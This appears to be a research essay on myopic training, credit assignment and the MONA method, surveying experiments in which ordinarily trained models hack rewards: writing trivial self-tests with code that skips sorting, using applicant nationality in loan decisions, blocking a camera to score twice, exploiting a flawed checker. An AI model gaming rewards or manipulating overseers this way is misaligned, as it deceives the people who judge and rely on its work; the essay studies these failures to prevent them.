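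Ngo objected that an overseer's mistake about one outcome would also affect their approval of the steps leading there. An overseer who wrongly believed that the storeroom was worth 100 would approve of every step towards it, and the robot would go there just as before. Ngo argued that we should count errors in the process that produces the approvals, not in the individual approvals. To provide the forecasts that a competitive agent needs, the overseer must in effect work out a reward function in their head and convert it into action values, which carries the same risks.

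Shah first answered that an overseer who saw a berry-collecting robot trying to take over the world would disapprove, and the robot would stop. Ngo replied that an overseer who gave rewards could penalise the same behaviour. Shah largely accepted this but thought that people are better at giving approval than at giving rewards. As an example, Shah described a program that was trained on a boat-racing game and went round in circles to collect points. A human judging each action would not have approved.

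Shah's main answer was that people often judge actions without predicting their results. Most people reject killing one person to save five with the victim's organs, and Shah doubted that they reach this view by comparing outcomes. Shah also expected the overseer, helped by other AI systems, to be more capable than the agent, but conceded that an overseer training an agent more capable than itself would probably have to judge actions by their consequences. Both agreed that their main disagreement was whether humans can approve of actions without judging them by their consequences.

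This answer does little to show that forecast-maximising policies are safe, because the score they maximise is by definition an estimate of consequences. An overseer who disapproves of theft regardless of its consequences is not making a forecast.

Farquhar and colleagues later accepted part of Ngo's point about competitiveness. They expect MONA to earn less reward than ordinary training, and cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably have rated the move poorly, so MONA would have had difficulty producing it. But they also prove that the method can do better than copying an expert. If the approval for an action is the return the expert would earn from the next state onward, the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert from every state.

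Knox and Stone's maze experiments provide some evidence for Shah's view. The trainers' excess praise did little harm to programs that maximised feedback one step at a time, but it kept many programs that added up future feedback from finishing the maze. However, the trainers could see the whole maze and easily tell which moves led to the goal, so the experiments did not test the long and difficult forecasts that worried Ngo.

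Another participant in the 2020 discussion doubted that approval would produce a dangerous policy, because many nearly independent judgements would all have to favour it. Ngo replied that the judgements are not independent when they all rest on the same forecast. Demski thought a useful definition of myopic training should support Shah's claim about small errors. Independent errors in an overseer's answers would be acceptable, but a wrong conclusion about human values that affected many later answers would not. He did not know how to turn this into a definition.

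## How far credit reaches back in the algorithms now in use

Training can remove immediate-reward policies only if credit for late rewards reaches the early actions that led to them. How well credit reaches those actions depends on the algorithm, the length of the task and the amount of noise, so experiments can help to show whether training removes these policies. In a survey published in April 2026 and since extended to cover work up to the end of July, Zhang counts 56 new methods of assigning credit in language models.

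### One reward shared by every action

With a single reward at the end and no discounting, credit reaches back to the start of the attempt. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so the first token of a 100-turn attempt gets as much credit as the last.

An immediate-reward policy has nothing to guide it here until the final action, because every earlier step earns zero whatever it does. If a task takes ten steps with two options each, and gives a reward only when all ten choices are right, a policy that guesses until the last step succeeds on average once in 512 attempts. But a language model starts with habits from pre-training rather than random guesses, and a desire for immediate reward would not change those habits on steps that earn nothing.

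Immediate and later reward conflict again when the model can end the attempt early. Suppose a coding agent can submit its work now with a 50 per cent chance of success, or test it for ten more turns and raise the chance to 80 per cent. If success earns a reward of 1, an immediate-reward policy submits now and gets 0.3 less per attempt, on average, than one that tests first. GRPO will penalise early submission as long as some attempts in the group include the tests.

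The drawback is imprecise credit. As Zhang points out, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. If a choice at turn 3 raises the chance of success from 45 to 55 per cent, it takes about 200 attempts with each option before the difference reaches twice its standard error. A choice that decides the whole outcome would be detectable within a handful of attempts.

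Zhang says this noise may lead to what the developers of RAGEN, a training framework, called the "echo trap", in which their agents ended up repeating the same tool call with the same parameters. But according to Zhang, the number of turns alone doesn't determine the amount of noise, which also depends on the baseline and on how the updates for different actions vary together.

### Critics that pass credit back

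PPO usually relies on a critic, and combines the critic's one-step grades into a longer sum:

Â_t = δ_t + γλδ_(t+1) + (γλ)²δ_(t+2) + ...

Here δ_t is the one-step grade from the actor-critic rule, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Only the one-step grade counts when λ = 0, but when λ = 1 the critic's later forecasts cancel out, leaving the observed return minus its forecast for the current state.

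Before the critic has learned anything, a reward that arrives n steps after an action adds only (γλ)ⁿ of its value to that action's credit. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, that is 0.36 after 20 steps and 0.04 after 64. After 1,000 tokens it is practically zero. γ devalues late rewards permanently, but λ does so only until the critic can predict them. The critic's forecast then rises as soon as an action makes a late reward more likely, and the action gets credit at once.

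At λ = 0, if a critic updates its forecasts in order, once per episode, the effect of a reward moves back one step each episode. A reward at the end of a 50-step task therefore takes 50 episodes to affect the forecast at the first step.

Accurate critics are hard to train for language models because they have to turn thousands of tokens into one reliable number. Zhang's survey describes VinePPO, which avoids the problem by restarting a solution from the middle several times and averaging the results. This is practical for mathematics, but an agent that has already changed files or sent web requests can't easily return to an earlier state. AgentPRM, also covered in the survey, therefore trains a critic from one-step comparisons. Its developers report that it needed only an eighth as much data as training on restarted attempts.

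An immediate-reward policy scores badly under an accurate critic, but it may score well under one that has not yet learned to predict the later rewards.

### Rewards for steps and credit for turns

Developers can also score each step of a solution. How far credit then reaches depends on how they combine the scores. An immediate-reward policy is at no disadvantage if each score affects only its own step, but it can be at a large disadvantage if later scores also count towards earlier steps.

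The scores are usually added up, but Zhang describes an alternative, PURE, that values a state by the worst score still to come. Suppose one line of reasoning scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores 0.6 three times. The sums are 1.9 and 1.8, so the first line ranks higher despite its serious error. Under PURE the second line ranks higher, because its worst score is 0.6 and the first line's is 0.1. An immediate-reward policy would choose the first line for its opening 0.9. Training on sums would reinforce that choice, while training on the worst score would penalise it.

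Other methods assign credit to whole turns. GiGPO looks for moments when several attempts reached the same state, and compares what happened after each action taken there. ArCHer trains a critic to estimate the value of each whole turn, including its effect on later turns, and then uses that estimate as the reward for the tokens within the turn. IGPO rewards a turn by how much it increases the estimated chance of success:

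c_t = log P(success | history up to turn t) − log P(success | history up to turn t − 1)

A search that raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.4 earns a reward of 0.69, and a further query that raises it from 0.4 to 0.5 earns 0.22. Because each turn's reward is a change in the forecast, a policy that cares only about immediate reward already chooses the action it expects to raise the forecast most. Ignoring later rewards hurts this policy only to the extent that the forecast is bad.

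The take-or-build task shows how much the result depends on the source of the credit. The table covers the case where building has a 60 per cent chance of success, rewards are not discounted, and the policy builds half the time.

| Source of credit | Grade for taking | Grade for building | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One total shared by all actions | −0.4 | +1.6 or −1.4, averaging +0.4 | Building |
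| Accurate critic, λ = 0 | −0.4 | +0.4 | Building |
| Critic that predicts zero everywhere, λ = 0 | +1 | 0 | Taking |
| Each step's own reward, less the average | +0.5 | −0.5 | Taking |

### The umbrella problem

Researchers often test credit assignment with the umbrella problem. In *On Temporal Credit Assignment and Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam and Griffiths describe the usual version, in which an agent sees a weather forecast and decides whether to take an umbrella. Nothing it does on the long journey that follows makes any difference. At the end it may rain, and the agent gets a reward if it has the umbrella and a penalty if it doesn't. Standard methods give more credit to recent actions, so Arumugam and Griffiths expect them to struggle more as the journey gets longer.

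*Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) used a noisy version with 50 steps. Each step before the last gives a reward of −0.08 or 0.12 at random. The last step gives 0.02 if the first action was right and −0.02 if it was wrong.

The right first action therefore adds 0.04 to the return compared with the wrong one, while the random payments make the return vary with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The difference reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 2,500 episodes with each choice. Immediate reward doesn't favor either choice, so an immediate-reward policy picks at random. This loses it 0.02 per episode on average, from a total of about 1, so it could easily survive a short training run.

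Ramesh and colleagues used γ = 1. Discounting would make things worse, because at γ = 0.95 the final 0.02 would be worth only about 0.0016 at the start. Even without discounting, a critic could rank the two states that can follow the first action in the wrong order. The 48 random payments that remain are worth 0.96 in total on average, so the true values of the two states are 0.98 and 0.94. The order would reverse if the critic underestimated the first and overestimated the second by little more than 2 per cent each.

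### Credit from hindsight

Hindsight credit assignment is meant to avoid crediting irrelevant actions. A second model learns to estimate, from a later reward, which action the policy probably took earlier. If knowing the reward doesn't help predict the action, that reward shouldn't affect how training treats the action.

Ramesh and colleagues estimate the value of action a in state s as

Q̂(s, a) = Σ γᵏ · [h_k(a | s, R_(t+k)) / π(a | s)] · R_(t+k)

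The sum includes the present reward and all later ones. The hindsight model estimates h_k, the probability that the policy took action a given the reward k steps later, and π is the probability of that action without knowledge of the reward.

If the policy picks each first action half the time, a random payment on the journey leaves both probabilities at one half. Both actions get a weight of 1, so the payment changes their values equally and its effect on the update cancels out. A final reward of 0.02 means the first action was right, so the right action gets a weight of 2 and the wrong one gets 0. The method works even for actions the policy didn't take, because it calculates a value for each of them.

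An earlier version of the method applied these weights only to later rewards and credited the present reward to the action the policy had just taken. In the umbrella problem, this meant that the random payments again affected the credit given to actions. The new version, Reward Hindsight Credit Assignment (R-HCA), removes this effect, and it learned faster than the earlier version and three actor-critic methods with different values of λ.

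A second test separated the effects of delay and noise. The agent moves a paddle to catch a fruit that falls one row at a time down a 40-row grid, but the paddle freezes after a set number of steps. When it froze after four steps and the random rewards were large, the actor-critic method failed almost entirely, while R-HCA did well. With smaller random rewards, the actor-critic method did best at nearly every delay. It also did much better than R-HCA at landing a simulated spacecraft, where useful feedback comes soon after each action.

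Standard methods can credit early actions despite a long delay, but they may fail when there is also a lot of noise. These results come from small programs in simple environments. A language model with one final reward gets no random rewards along the way, but its other choices and the environment still make the outcome noisy.

Language-model versions of hindsight credit often ask a model to read the finished transcript and judge what mattered. Zhang warns that knowing the outcome doesn't separate luck from a real contribution, and gives an example in which even the sign of the credit can't be determined from the logs. A server is in one of two hidden modes with equal probability. In the logs, the agent always does A in the first mode and B in the second, and always succeeds. It may be that A works in both modes and B fails in the first, or that B works in both and A fails in the second.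 The logs would be the same in both cases, but A is the better action in the first case and the worse one in the second. Restoring the same state and trying both actions would show which case holds.

### Late rewards under myopic training

Credit can also reach further back than developers intend. In the cooperation test by Krueger and colleagues, described earlier, cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next step's reward by 1. With γ = 0, agents trained with plain policy gradient learned to defect, but some Q-learning runs and population-based training produced agents that cooperated.

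In a larger set of experiments, Q-learning ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. It kept cooperating when the researchers extended some runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. But the cooperation depended on an unusual start, in which the agent was given one invented memory of a bad defection and placed in a state where it had just cooperated. Without a start of this kind, Q-learning always learned to defect.

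The payoffs can sustain this pattern. The agent occasionally tries a random action, and while it is mostly cooperating, a random defection usually earns 0.5. This raises its estimate for defecting until defecting looks better than cooperating. The agent then defects several times in a row, mostly earning −0.5, and the estimate falls until cooperating looks better again. The cycle repeats, with long spells of cooperation and short spells of defection.

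Selection among whole agents was a more general way to credit earlier actions. Population-based training replaces the worst 20 per cent of agents with copies of the best 20 per cent, and agents score well when their past cooperation has left them in a good position. This effect appeared mainly with large populations and frequent selection.

Even selection based on a single step could remove an agent that defects. Krueger and colleagues imagine five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. One starts to defect and earns 0.5, so the procedure copies it over another agent. At the next step, the original defector's earlier defection lowers its reward to −0.5, the lowest in the group, and the procedure overwrites it.

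A third experiment used a simulated news service, in which recommending an article changed what users liked and which users came back. The recommenders trained only to predict the next click. With population-based selection, their accuracy improved faster, but users' interests also shifted faster and further. Selection led to larger shifts than ordinary training at the same accuracy only once accuracy passed 60 per cent.

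Moving each agent to a different copy of its environment at every step greatly reduced cooperation in the simple test, because the benefit of cooperating then went to another agent. Moving the agents didn't help in the news service.

Language-model developers add this kind of selection when they train several versions of a model and keep the one that does best on long tasks. It could favour far-sighted behaviour even if every update used γ = 0. Carlsmith cautions that such outer loops may influence behaviour much less than the gradient updates do, since they choose among a few finished candidates.

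### Gradients between tokens

In language models, training on a later token can also change the calculations at earlier ones, without relying on credit for actions. Most language models are transformers, which carry out a calculation at each token and let later tokens use the results through a mechanism called attention. When training adjusts the model to do better on token 500, the gradient runs back through attention into the calculations at the tokens before it.

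In a two-token example, let c be the share of the first token's calculation that prepares for the second. Preparation raises the first token's error by 0.2c and lowers the second's by 0.5c. The total error falls by 0.3c, so training on both errors increases c. If the trainer blocks the gradient from the second token's error to the first token's calculation, only the 0.2c increase affects how c is trained, and training reduces c.

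Carlsmith mentions this effect as a warning about episodes. Someone who treated each next-token prediction as a separate episode might wrongly conclude that training never pushes a language model to look further ahead.

In reinforcement learning at γ = 0, a later token's reward also changes earlier calculations, because the token's probability depends on them. The reward does not give credit for the choice of an earlier token, because the gradient can't pass through the random draw that picked that token. A model could therefore learn to prepare for later tokens in its internal calculations while still choosing each token for its immediate reward.

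Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine tested how much this matters in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024) by training models with these backward gradients cut. They asked whether models prepare for later tokens with calculations that are useless for the present one, or whether the calculations that help now also happen to help later. They found clear evidence of preparation on an artificial task. On ordinary text, the second explanation fitted better, although preparation increased with model size.

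### Longer horizons in dialogue

In their CollabLLM experiments, Wu and colleagues compared short and long horizons more directly, rewarding responses based on simulations of the next few turns. Another language model played the user, and the score for the whole conversation combined task success with an engagement rating, minus a length penalty.

On a document-writing task, the researchers compared rewards based only on the present response with rewards that also covered the next one, two or three turns. The longer-horizon rewards produced better documents, shorter conversations and more engagement. Extending the window generally helped, and the researchers chose two turns as a good balance between benefit and added computation. One of the short-horizon rewards used the same kinds of score with no simulated turns, so comparing it with the longer-horizon rewards comes close to isolating the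 effect of the horizon.

The headline results are less clear on that point. The best-known version of the trained model solved 16.5 per cent of the mathematics problems, against 12.5 per cent for the original model with instructions to ask questions. On programming tasks it reached 13.0 per cent, against 11.0. Neither comparison model had received any extra training, so some of the gain could come from extra training of any kind. In a study with 201 people, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time spent by 10.4 per cent.

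These results suggest that policies trained on the present response alone do noticeably worse in conversations, even over two or three turns. They don't show that the improved model cares about later turns. Each response got its own reward, based on simulated later turns, so a model that cared only about that reward would have learned the same behaviour.

### Research tasks of several hours

Current agents often do well on tasks far longer than these conversations. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

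A policy that chose whichever action earned the most reward at the next step would probably fail at most such tasks, unless every step had its own reward for progress towards the finished work. The results are therefore good evidence that these agents do not behave as immediate-reward policies over a whole task. They are weaker evidence about the role of reinforcement learning, since pre-training on human writing also teaches models to follow plans. The gap between 79 and 25 per cent doesn't measure foresight, because the two kinds of task demand different skills.

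## Whether it matters who makes the forecast

A forecast-maximising policy could be following a critic's estimates or an overseer's forecasts. Both are guesses about what an action will lead to, but it matters which one supplies the score, because their errors differ and evidence changes them in different ways.

Suppose a policy can go to state A or state B. The forecast return is 5 for A and 4 for B, but the actual return is 2 for A and 4 for B. Training that grades the policy by the forecast pushes it towards A, while training that grades it by observed returns pushes it towards B.

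If a critic makes the forecast, the error doesn't last, because the critic learns from returns and each visit to A moves its estimate towards 2. If every visit closes a tenth of the remaining gap, the estimate falls to 4.7, 4.43, 4.19 and then 3.97, and after four visits B looks better. But the policy keeps going to A if the forecast comes from an overseer who never revises it.

A critic's underestimates can last longer, as in the take-or-build task, because the policy avoids the states that would expose them.

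### Errors in the forecast and errors in the reward

The example assumes that the recorded reward is correct. Suppose instead that the policy can tamper with a measuring device in state A, so that the device records 5 when the real result is worth 2. An overseer who understands what happens in A values it at 2, while a critic values it at 5, and further visits confirm the critic's estimate because the device records 5 each time.

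| Case | Overseer's forecast for A and B | Recorded reward | Real worth | Policy graded by the overseer | Policy graded by a trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer is mistaken | 5 and 4 | 2 and 4 | 2 and 4 | Goes to A | Goes to B |
| The recorded reward is wrong | 2 and 4 | 5 and 4 | 2 and 4 | Goes to B | Goes to A |

A critic therefore corrects mistakes about what the reward will be, but it also learns any mistakes in the reward itself. An overseer can avoid learning the reward's mistakes only by judging what the state is really worth. An overseer who revised the forecast after every visit, but saw only the recorded 5 and missed the tampering, would end up agreeing with the critic.

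Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for cases like the one in the bottom row. It trains each step on that step's own reward plus an overseer's approval. Their experiments compare MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks where a multi-step strategy can earn a high recorded reward for bad work.

### Writing the tests and then the code

In the first task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed language model graded the tests for validity and correctness but ignored how well they covered the problem. The reward for the code was the share of Gemini's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The reward for the tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the code.

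Farquhar and colleagues prepared 1,149 problems, using 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. Each came with 10 to 20 reliable tests, which they held back to measure how good the code really was. The model was already good at such problems, so they left room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions.

Both methods used the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the tests with the reward for the code, while MONA credited each step only with its own reward. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training reached a higher recorded reward than MONA but did worse on the held-back tests.

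In the transcripts, both models made fewer obvious mistakes after 300 to 400 training steps, but the model with ordinary training was already writing narrower tests. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of each word in a string, all its tests used a single word or an empty string, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences. After about 500 steps, the model with ordinary training typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it used a list that was already in order. Its code returned the list unchanged, while the MONA model's code sorted it. Leaving out the sorting made the code eight characters shorter, which reduced the length penalty by 0.016.

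An example shows why the credit had this effect. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests get the same grade, and the model's code would pass 70 per cent of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training credits the choice of trivial tests with the extra 0.3 in reward that the code earns. MONA gives that choice no credit for the extra reward, because the reward for the code belongs to the next step.

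However, MONA didn't reward thorough tests either, since the grader ignored coverage. The model's better tests presumably came from habits it already had, which per-step training didn't discourage. The grader's approval was therefore an incomplete forecast of how useful the tests would be. Even so, the model wrote better programs when the reward for the code wasn't passed back to the tests.

The MONA model could still have cheated within a single step by writing code that recognises the expected tests and returns a stored answer for each.

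In the second language-model task, the model decided on loan applications and was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that decisions based on finances alone could score at most 0.4 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. In five runs of each method, ordinary training exceeded this limit, and MONA roughly reached it. Changing the nationality in otherwise identical applications sharply lowered the score of the model with ordinary training, so nationality had influenced its decisions. The MONA model's score hardly changed.

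### Blocking the camera

Camera Dropbox, the third task, is a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera is pointed at the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in, so an agent that behaves as intended earns a reward of 1. But if the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can then get both boxes into the hole for a reward of 2. Each step reduces the reward by 0.01.

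If the intended route takes 10 steps and the hack takes 25, they earn 0.90 and 1.75. The reward the researchers had in mind subtracts 1 for the second box instead of adding 1, so the intended route would still earn 0.90 but the hack would earn −0.25.

Farquhar and colleagues simulated an overseer by calculating the best policy for the intended reward and using its values as approvals. They then varied the optimisation horizon, the number of steps over which the agent maximises reward. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent pushed in one box and stopped. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera more often.

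The researchers also added random noise to the approvals to imitate less reliable overseers. With noisier approvals, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well. But even with a lot of noise, it could do the task well without hacking at some horizon. With no approvals, it also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, though it avoided hacking better than with very noisy ones.

How far ahead an agent can safely look also depends on how hard the hack is. In another version of the grid, the boxes were partly transparent, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. Developers would rarely know how hard the easiest hack is, so they would have to guess cautiously.

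Farquhar and colleagues repeated the comparison with a neural network trained by PPO, averaging ten runs of each method. The agent again learned to block the camera under ordinary training, and it learned the intended behaviour under MONA. They also started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the hack in about as many steps as it had needed to learn the task from scratch. MONA therefore prevents the agent from discovering the hack and also removes the reward for a hack the agent already knows.

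The approvals in this task reflected the fact that nobody wanted the second box, which a critic trained on the recorded reward could not have learned. A policy that maximises optimal values one step at a time is optimal for the reward used to calculate those values. The optimal policy for the recorded reward blocks the camera, so if we calculated the approvals from that reward, MONA would learn to block the camera while looking only one step ahead.

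### A reproduction with learned approvals

Nathan Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, from March 2026, gives figures for the PPO comparison. The agent with ordinary training hacked the reward 91.5 per cent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. The MONA agent hacked the reward 0.0 per cent of the time and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath reran the version that uses exact calculation instead of a neural network, but took these PPO figures from the results that Farquhar and colleagues released.

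Heath then replaced the perfect approvals with learned ones. One classifier estimated the chance that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and another the chance that it would lead to hacking. The approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

This is weak evidence that learned approvals are safe. The best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. It is also hard to train a classifier to predict hacking when nobody can recognise hacking as it happens, and MONA is meant for those cases.

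### When the approval measures an outcome

The clearest evidence that the source of the forecast matters comes from a variation on the loan task. In that task, the model summarises the application and then makes a decision from its summary. Farquhar and colleagues still trained each step separately, but they changed how they approved the summaries. Originally, they asked a language model to judge each summary. In the variation, they had a frozen model, which training did not change, decide on the loan from the summary, and they used the score for that decision as the approval for the summary.

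The model being trained quickly learned to exploit this, and nationality again influenced the decisions. Training was equally short-sighted in both versions (γ = 0), but the new approval measured a consequence of the summary. The summary affected the frozen model's decision, which affected the score, and that score immediately counted as the summary's reward.

Averaged over many decisions, this score is the expected return from a summary when the frozen model makes the next decision. An accurate critic for the frozen model would predict the same number, so the experiment suggests what would happen if a critic supplied the approvals, even though the experiment didn't use one.

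Freezing the second model stops the model being trained from coordinating with its own later behaviour. This rules out two-step hacks that require both steps to change together, but it may not prevent hacks that work without that coordination. To test this, the researchers gave the summaries from ordinary training to a frozen model and measured how much of the score disappeared. Early in training, little of it did, which suggests that the first hack worked even when the model making the decision had learned nothing about it. Later, more of the score disappeared, as training found a better hack that depended on changes to both steps.

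This result comes from one task and one family of models. But it compares two sources of approval under the same kind of training, which makes it more informative here than the comparisons between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Judging an action after seeing how it turned out

Ngo and Shah had already argued about this kind of approval in 2020. Ngo illustrated the advantage of waiting with an agent that sends an email. In ordinary training, the overseer can give zero reward at first and a higher reward when a good reply arrives, but in per-step training the overseer has to score the action before anyone has replied.

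Shah replied that the overseer could watch the whole episode and then approve or disapprove of each action separately. Ngo answered that this would give up the protection that per-step training was supposed to offer. If an agent's first ten actions mislead the overseer into thinking the resulting state is excellent, an overseer who looks back over the episode will approve of all ten, and training will reinforce them. Ordinary training would also reinforce them if the overseer gave one large reward at the end.

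Shah agreed that if the worry is manipulation over ten actions, the overseer shouldn't wait ten actions before judging. Ngo later called Shah's proposal "semi-myopia" and described it as a compromise, because it loses less performance than judging every action in advance but is more open to manipulation. The frozen-model result, which Shah helped report, supports Ngo's point.

The same objection applies to VinePPO and other methods that score a step by restarting the solution from that step. Farquhar and colleagues rule out step rewards made this way because those rewards depend on what the step led to.

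Suppose a program with a flaw checks the final answers to a set of problems. When the model continues from one step of a solution, it reasons honestly, and the checker accepts 4 of its 8 attempts. When it continues from another step, it exploits the flaw, and the checker accepts 7 of 8. The steps get rewards of 0.5 and 0.875, so training favours the step that leads to the exploit, even at γ = 0. An overseer who read both steps without seeing the results might well prefer the first. If the checker were reliable, there would be nothing to exploit, and the objection to step rewards from restarted attempts would be much weaker.

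### How accurate the forecaster may be

Approval can depend on outcomes to varying degrees. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| Source of the approval | What training can still reward |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Actions that would help the overseer's own plan |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | Actions whose usefulness the overseer can see |
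| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes the prediction | Hacks that the forecaster foresees and the overseer does not recognise |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting reward | Hacks that the overseer might complete by accident |
| The AI finishes the task in a simulator | Hacks that work in the simulator |
| The AI finishes the task in reality | Everything that ordinary training rewards |

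They expect the second option to be right in many cases and used it in their main language-model experiments. The first option is safer but more restrictive, because people can often judge a plan they could not have thought of or carried out. The frozen-model experiment illustrates the weakness of the fourth option.

The third option isn't necessarily an improvement, even if it forecasts better, because traders in a prediction market make money by predicting the score correctly, whatever the reason for it. If they noticed that a loan summary would lead to a high score because of the applicant's nationality, they would forecast a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

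Accurate simulators have the same drawback. Farquhar and colleagues accept that letting the AI finish the task in a perfect simulator would create much the same incentives as ordinary training. A flawed simulator at least gives the AI no reason to exploit features of the real world that the simulator leaves out. They have since clarified that a human overseer should not use a highly accurate simulator to see the future and then simply rate the outcome. A more accurate forecast of a reward can therefore be less safe if the AI can earn that reward in unwanted ways.

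This comes close to conceding Ngo's broader objection that an overseer who can predict well enough to train a capable agent is in effect already judging outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues could reply that their overseer approves an action only after seeing for themselves why it would help. That requirement can exclude a hack even when the overseer predicts well, though it also reduces performance, as described earlier.

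Keeping outcomes out of the approval also rules out one way to reduce single-step hacks such as flattery. Other researchers have proposed showing people the simulated results of a chatbot's advice before they rate it, so that flattering but bad advice gets a low rating. Farquhar and colleagues would rather address flattery in other ways, such as giving overseers more help, than risk bringing back multi-step hacks. They left it to others to test the full range of approvals in a realistic setting. Heath's experiments do not include approvals based on finishing the task.

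### Adding up forecasts as if they were rewards

The dangers discussed so far come from mistakes in a forecast or in the reward it predicts, but even perfectly accurate forecasts of the right reward can mislead an agent that adds them up. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies what happens when a reward function mixes the reward for being in a state with the state's value, meaning the later rewards it makes likely.

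Their example has three states. Nothing of interest happens in the common state, and an agent that tries to leave it succeeds with only a small probability ε at each step. An agent that succeeds reaches the instrumental goal, which gives a reward of −1 per step and is useful only as a way to get further. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and returns the agent to the common state.

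Suppose ε is 0.02 and M is 100. An agent that always tries to move spends an average of 50 steps in the common state, then one step at each goal. It earns 99 every 52 steps, or about 1.9 per step. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal loses 1 per step, which is the worst possible result.

The value of each state follows from these numbers. The table gives it relative to the common state, since only the differences matter.

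| State | Reward | Value relative to the common state |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 95.2 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 98.1 |

An agent that looks one step ahead using these values behaves exactly as the best far-sighted agent would. At the instrumental goal, staying leads to a state worth 95.2 and moving on leads to one worth 98.1, so the agent moves on. In the common state, it tries to leave because that gives it a chance of reaching a better state.

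Suppose a far-sighted agent receives the same values as rewards and maximises their long-run average. It collects 95.2 at every step if it stays at the instrumental goal, but averages only about 3.7 if it keeps moving, because it then spends most of its time in the common state. So it stays and never reaches the terminal goal again.

The carpenter who wants good marks illustrates the same contrast. Suppose the foreman accurately marks each day by how close the house is to completion, and the carpenter starts again on an empty plot after finishing a house. A carpenter who cares only about today's mark hangs the last door, because a finished house gets the best mark. A carpenter who wants the highest total leaves the door off and collects nearly perfect marks indefinitely.

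### How little mixing is enough

Marklund and colleagues define the degree of mixing as a number β, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. A faulty reward function r̂ mixes reward and value to degree β if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V

Here r is the true reward, V is the value, and c (which is positive) and k are constants that change only the scale and the starting point. With the numbers above, a β of about 0.03 is enough to keep the agent at the instrumental goal. The paper proves that for any fixed minimum degree of mixing, however small, the agent gets the worst possible result if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

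Developers can make this mistake unintentionally. Many of them learn a reward function from people's choices between short clips of behaviour, assuming that people prefer the clip that contains more reward. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), give the example of a robot looking for treasure in a grid. If the robot doesn't reach the treasure in either of two clips, most people would still choose the clip in which it moves closer. But the two clips contain the same reward, so the developers' assumption implies that people have no preference between them.

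Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single moves from the same state and take into account the value of where each move leads, the usual method, given enough data, learns the value function itself, apart from a constant. In the three-state example with ε = 0.02, an agent trained with that function as its reward stays at the instrumental goal whenever M is above about 1.02. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

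Something like this happened in an experiment on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder to get a key. Marklund and colleagues explain that the learned reward gave the agent credit for being in promising positions, so the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist that treats obsessive handwashing. If it earned a reward each time a patient delayed washing for a minute, it might never move on to the longer exercises that would cure the patient and end the rewards.

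For the failure to occur, the agent must be unable to visit the most rewarding states often, and there must be states with high value but little reward where it can easily stay. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect that real reward functions will rarely fit their exact definition of mixing. But the loops that Knox and Stone found in their maze had a similar cause, since their programs also added up feedback that already took the future into account. The trainers' excess praise made the problem worse in the maze, while in the three-state example the problem occurs without any bias.

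There are at least two ways to make forecasts safe to add up. The first is to reward an action by its optimal advantage, which measures how it compares with the best action available. In the three-state example, moving on from the instrumental goal has an advantage of 0, while each step of staying there has an advantage of −2.9, so an agent that adds up advantages moves on. Marklund and colleagues cite earlier work which found that this reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but that agents did poorly in practice when the learned reward only approximated the advantage. The second way is to reward changes in a forecast, as IGPO does. Over a whole attempt, these rewards add up to the last forecast minus the first, so waiting in a promising state adds nothing.

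The second is to count the forecast only once. Van Roy describes a model of people's choices that scores a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of its final state, and learns the reward and the value separately. Farquhar and colleagues' formula for longer-horizon versions of MONA has the same structure, with ordinary rewards for a fixed number of steps and a single approval at the end. If a developer instead added up approvals from every step, each an estimate of the value of the state reached, the agent would have a reason to stay in states where its prospects looked good.

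## What trained policies compute, and which tests could tell the motives apart

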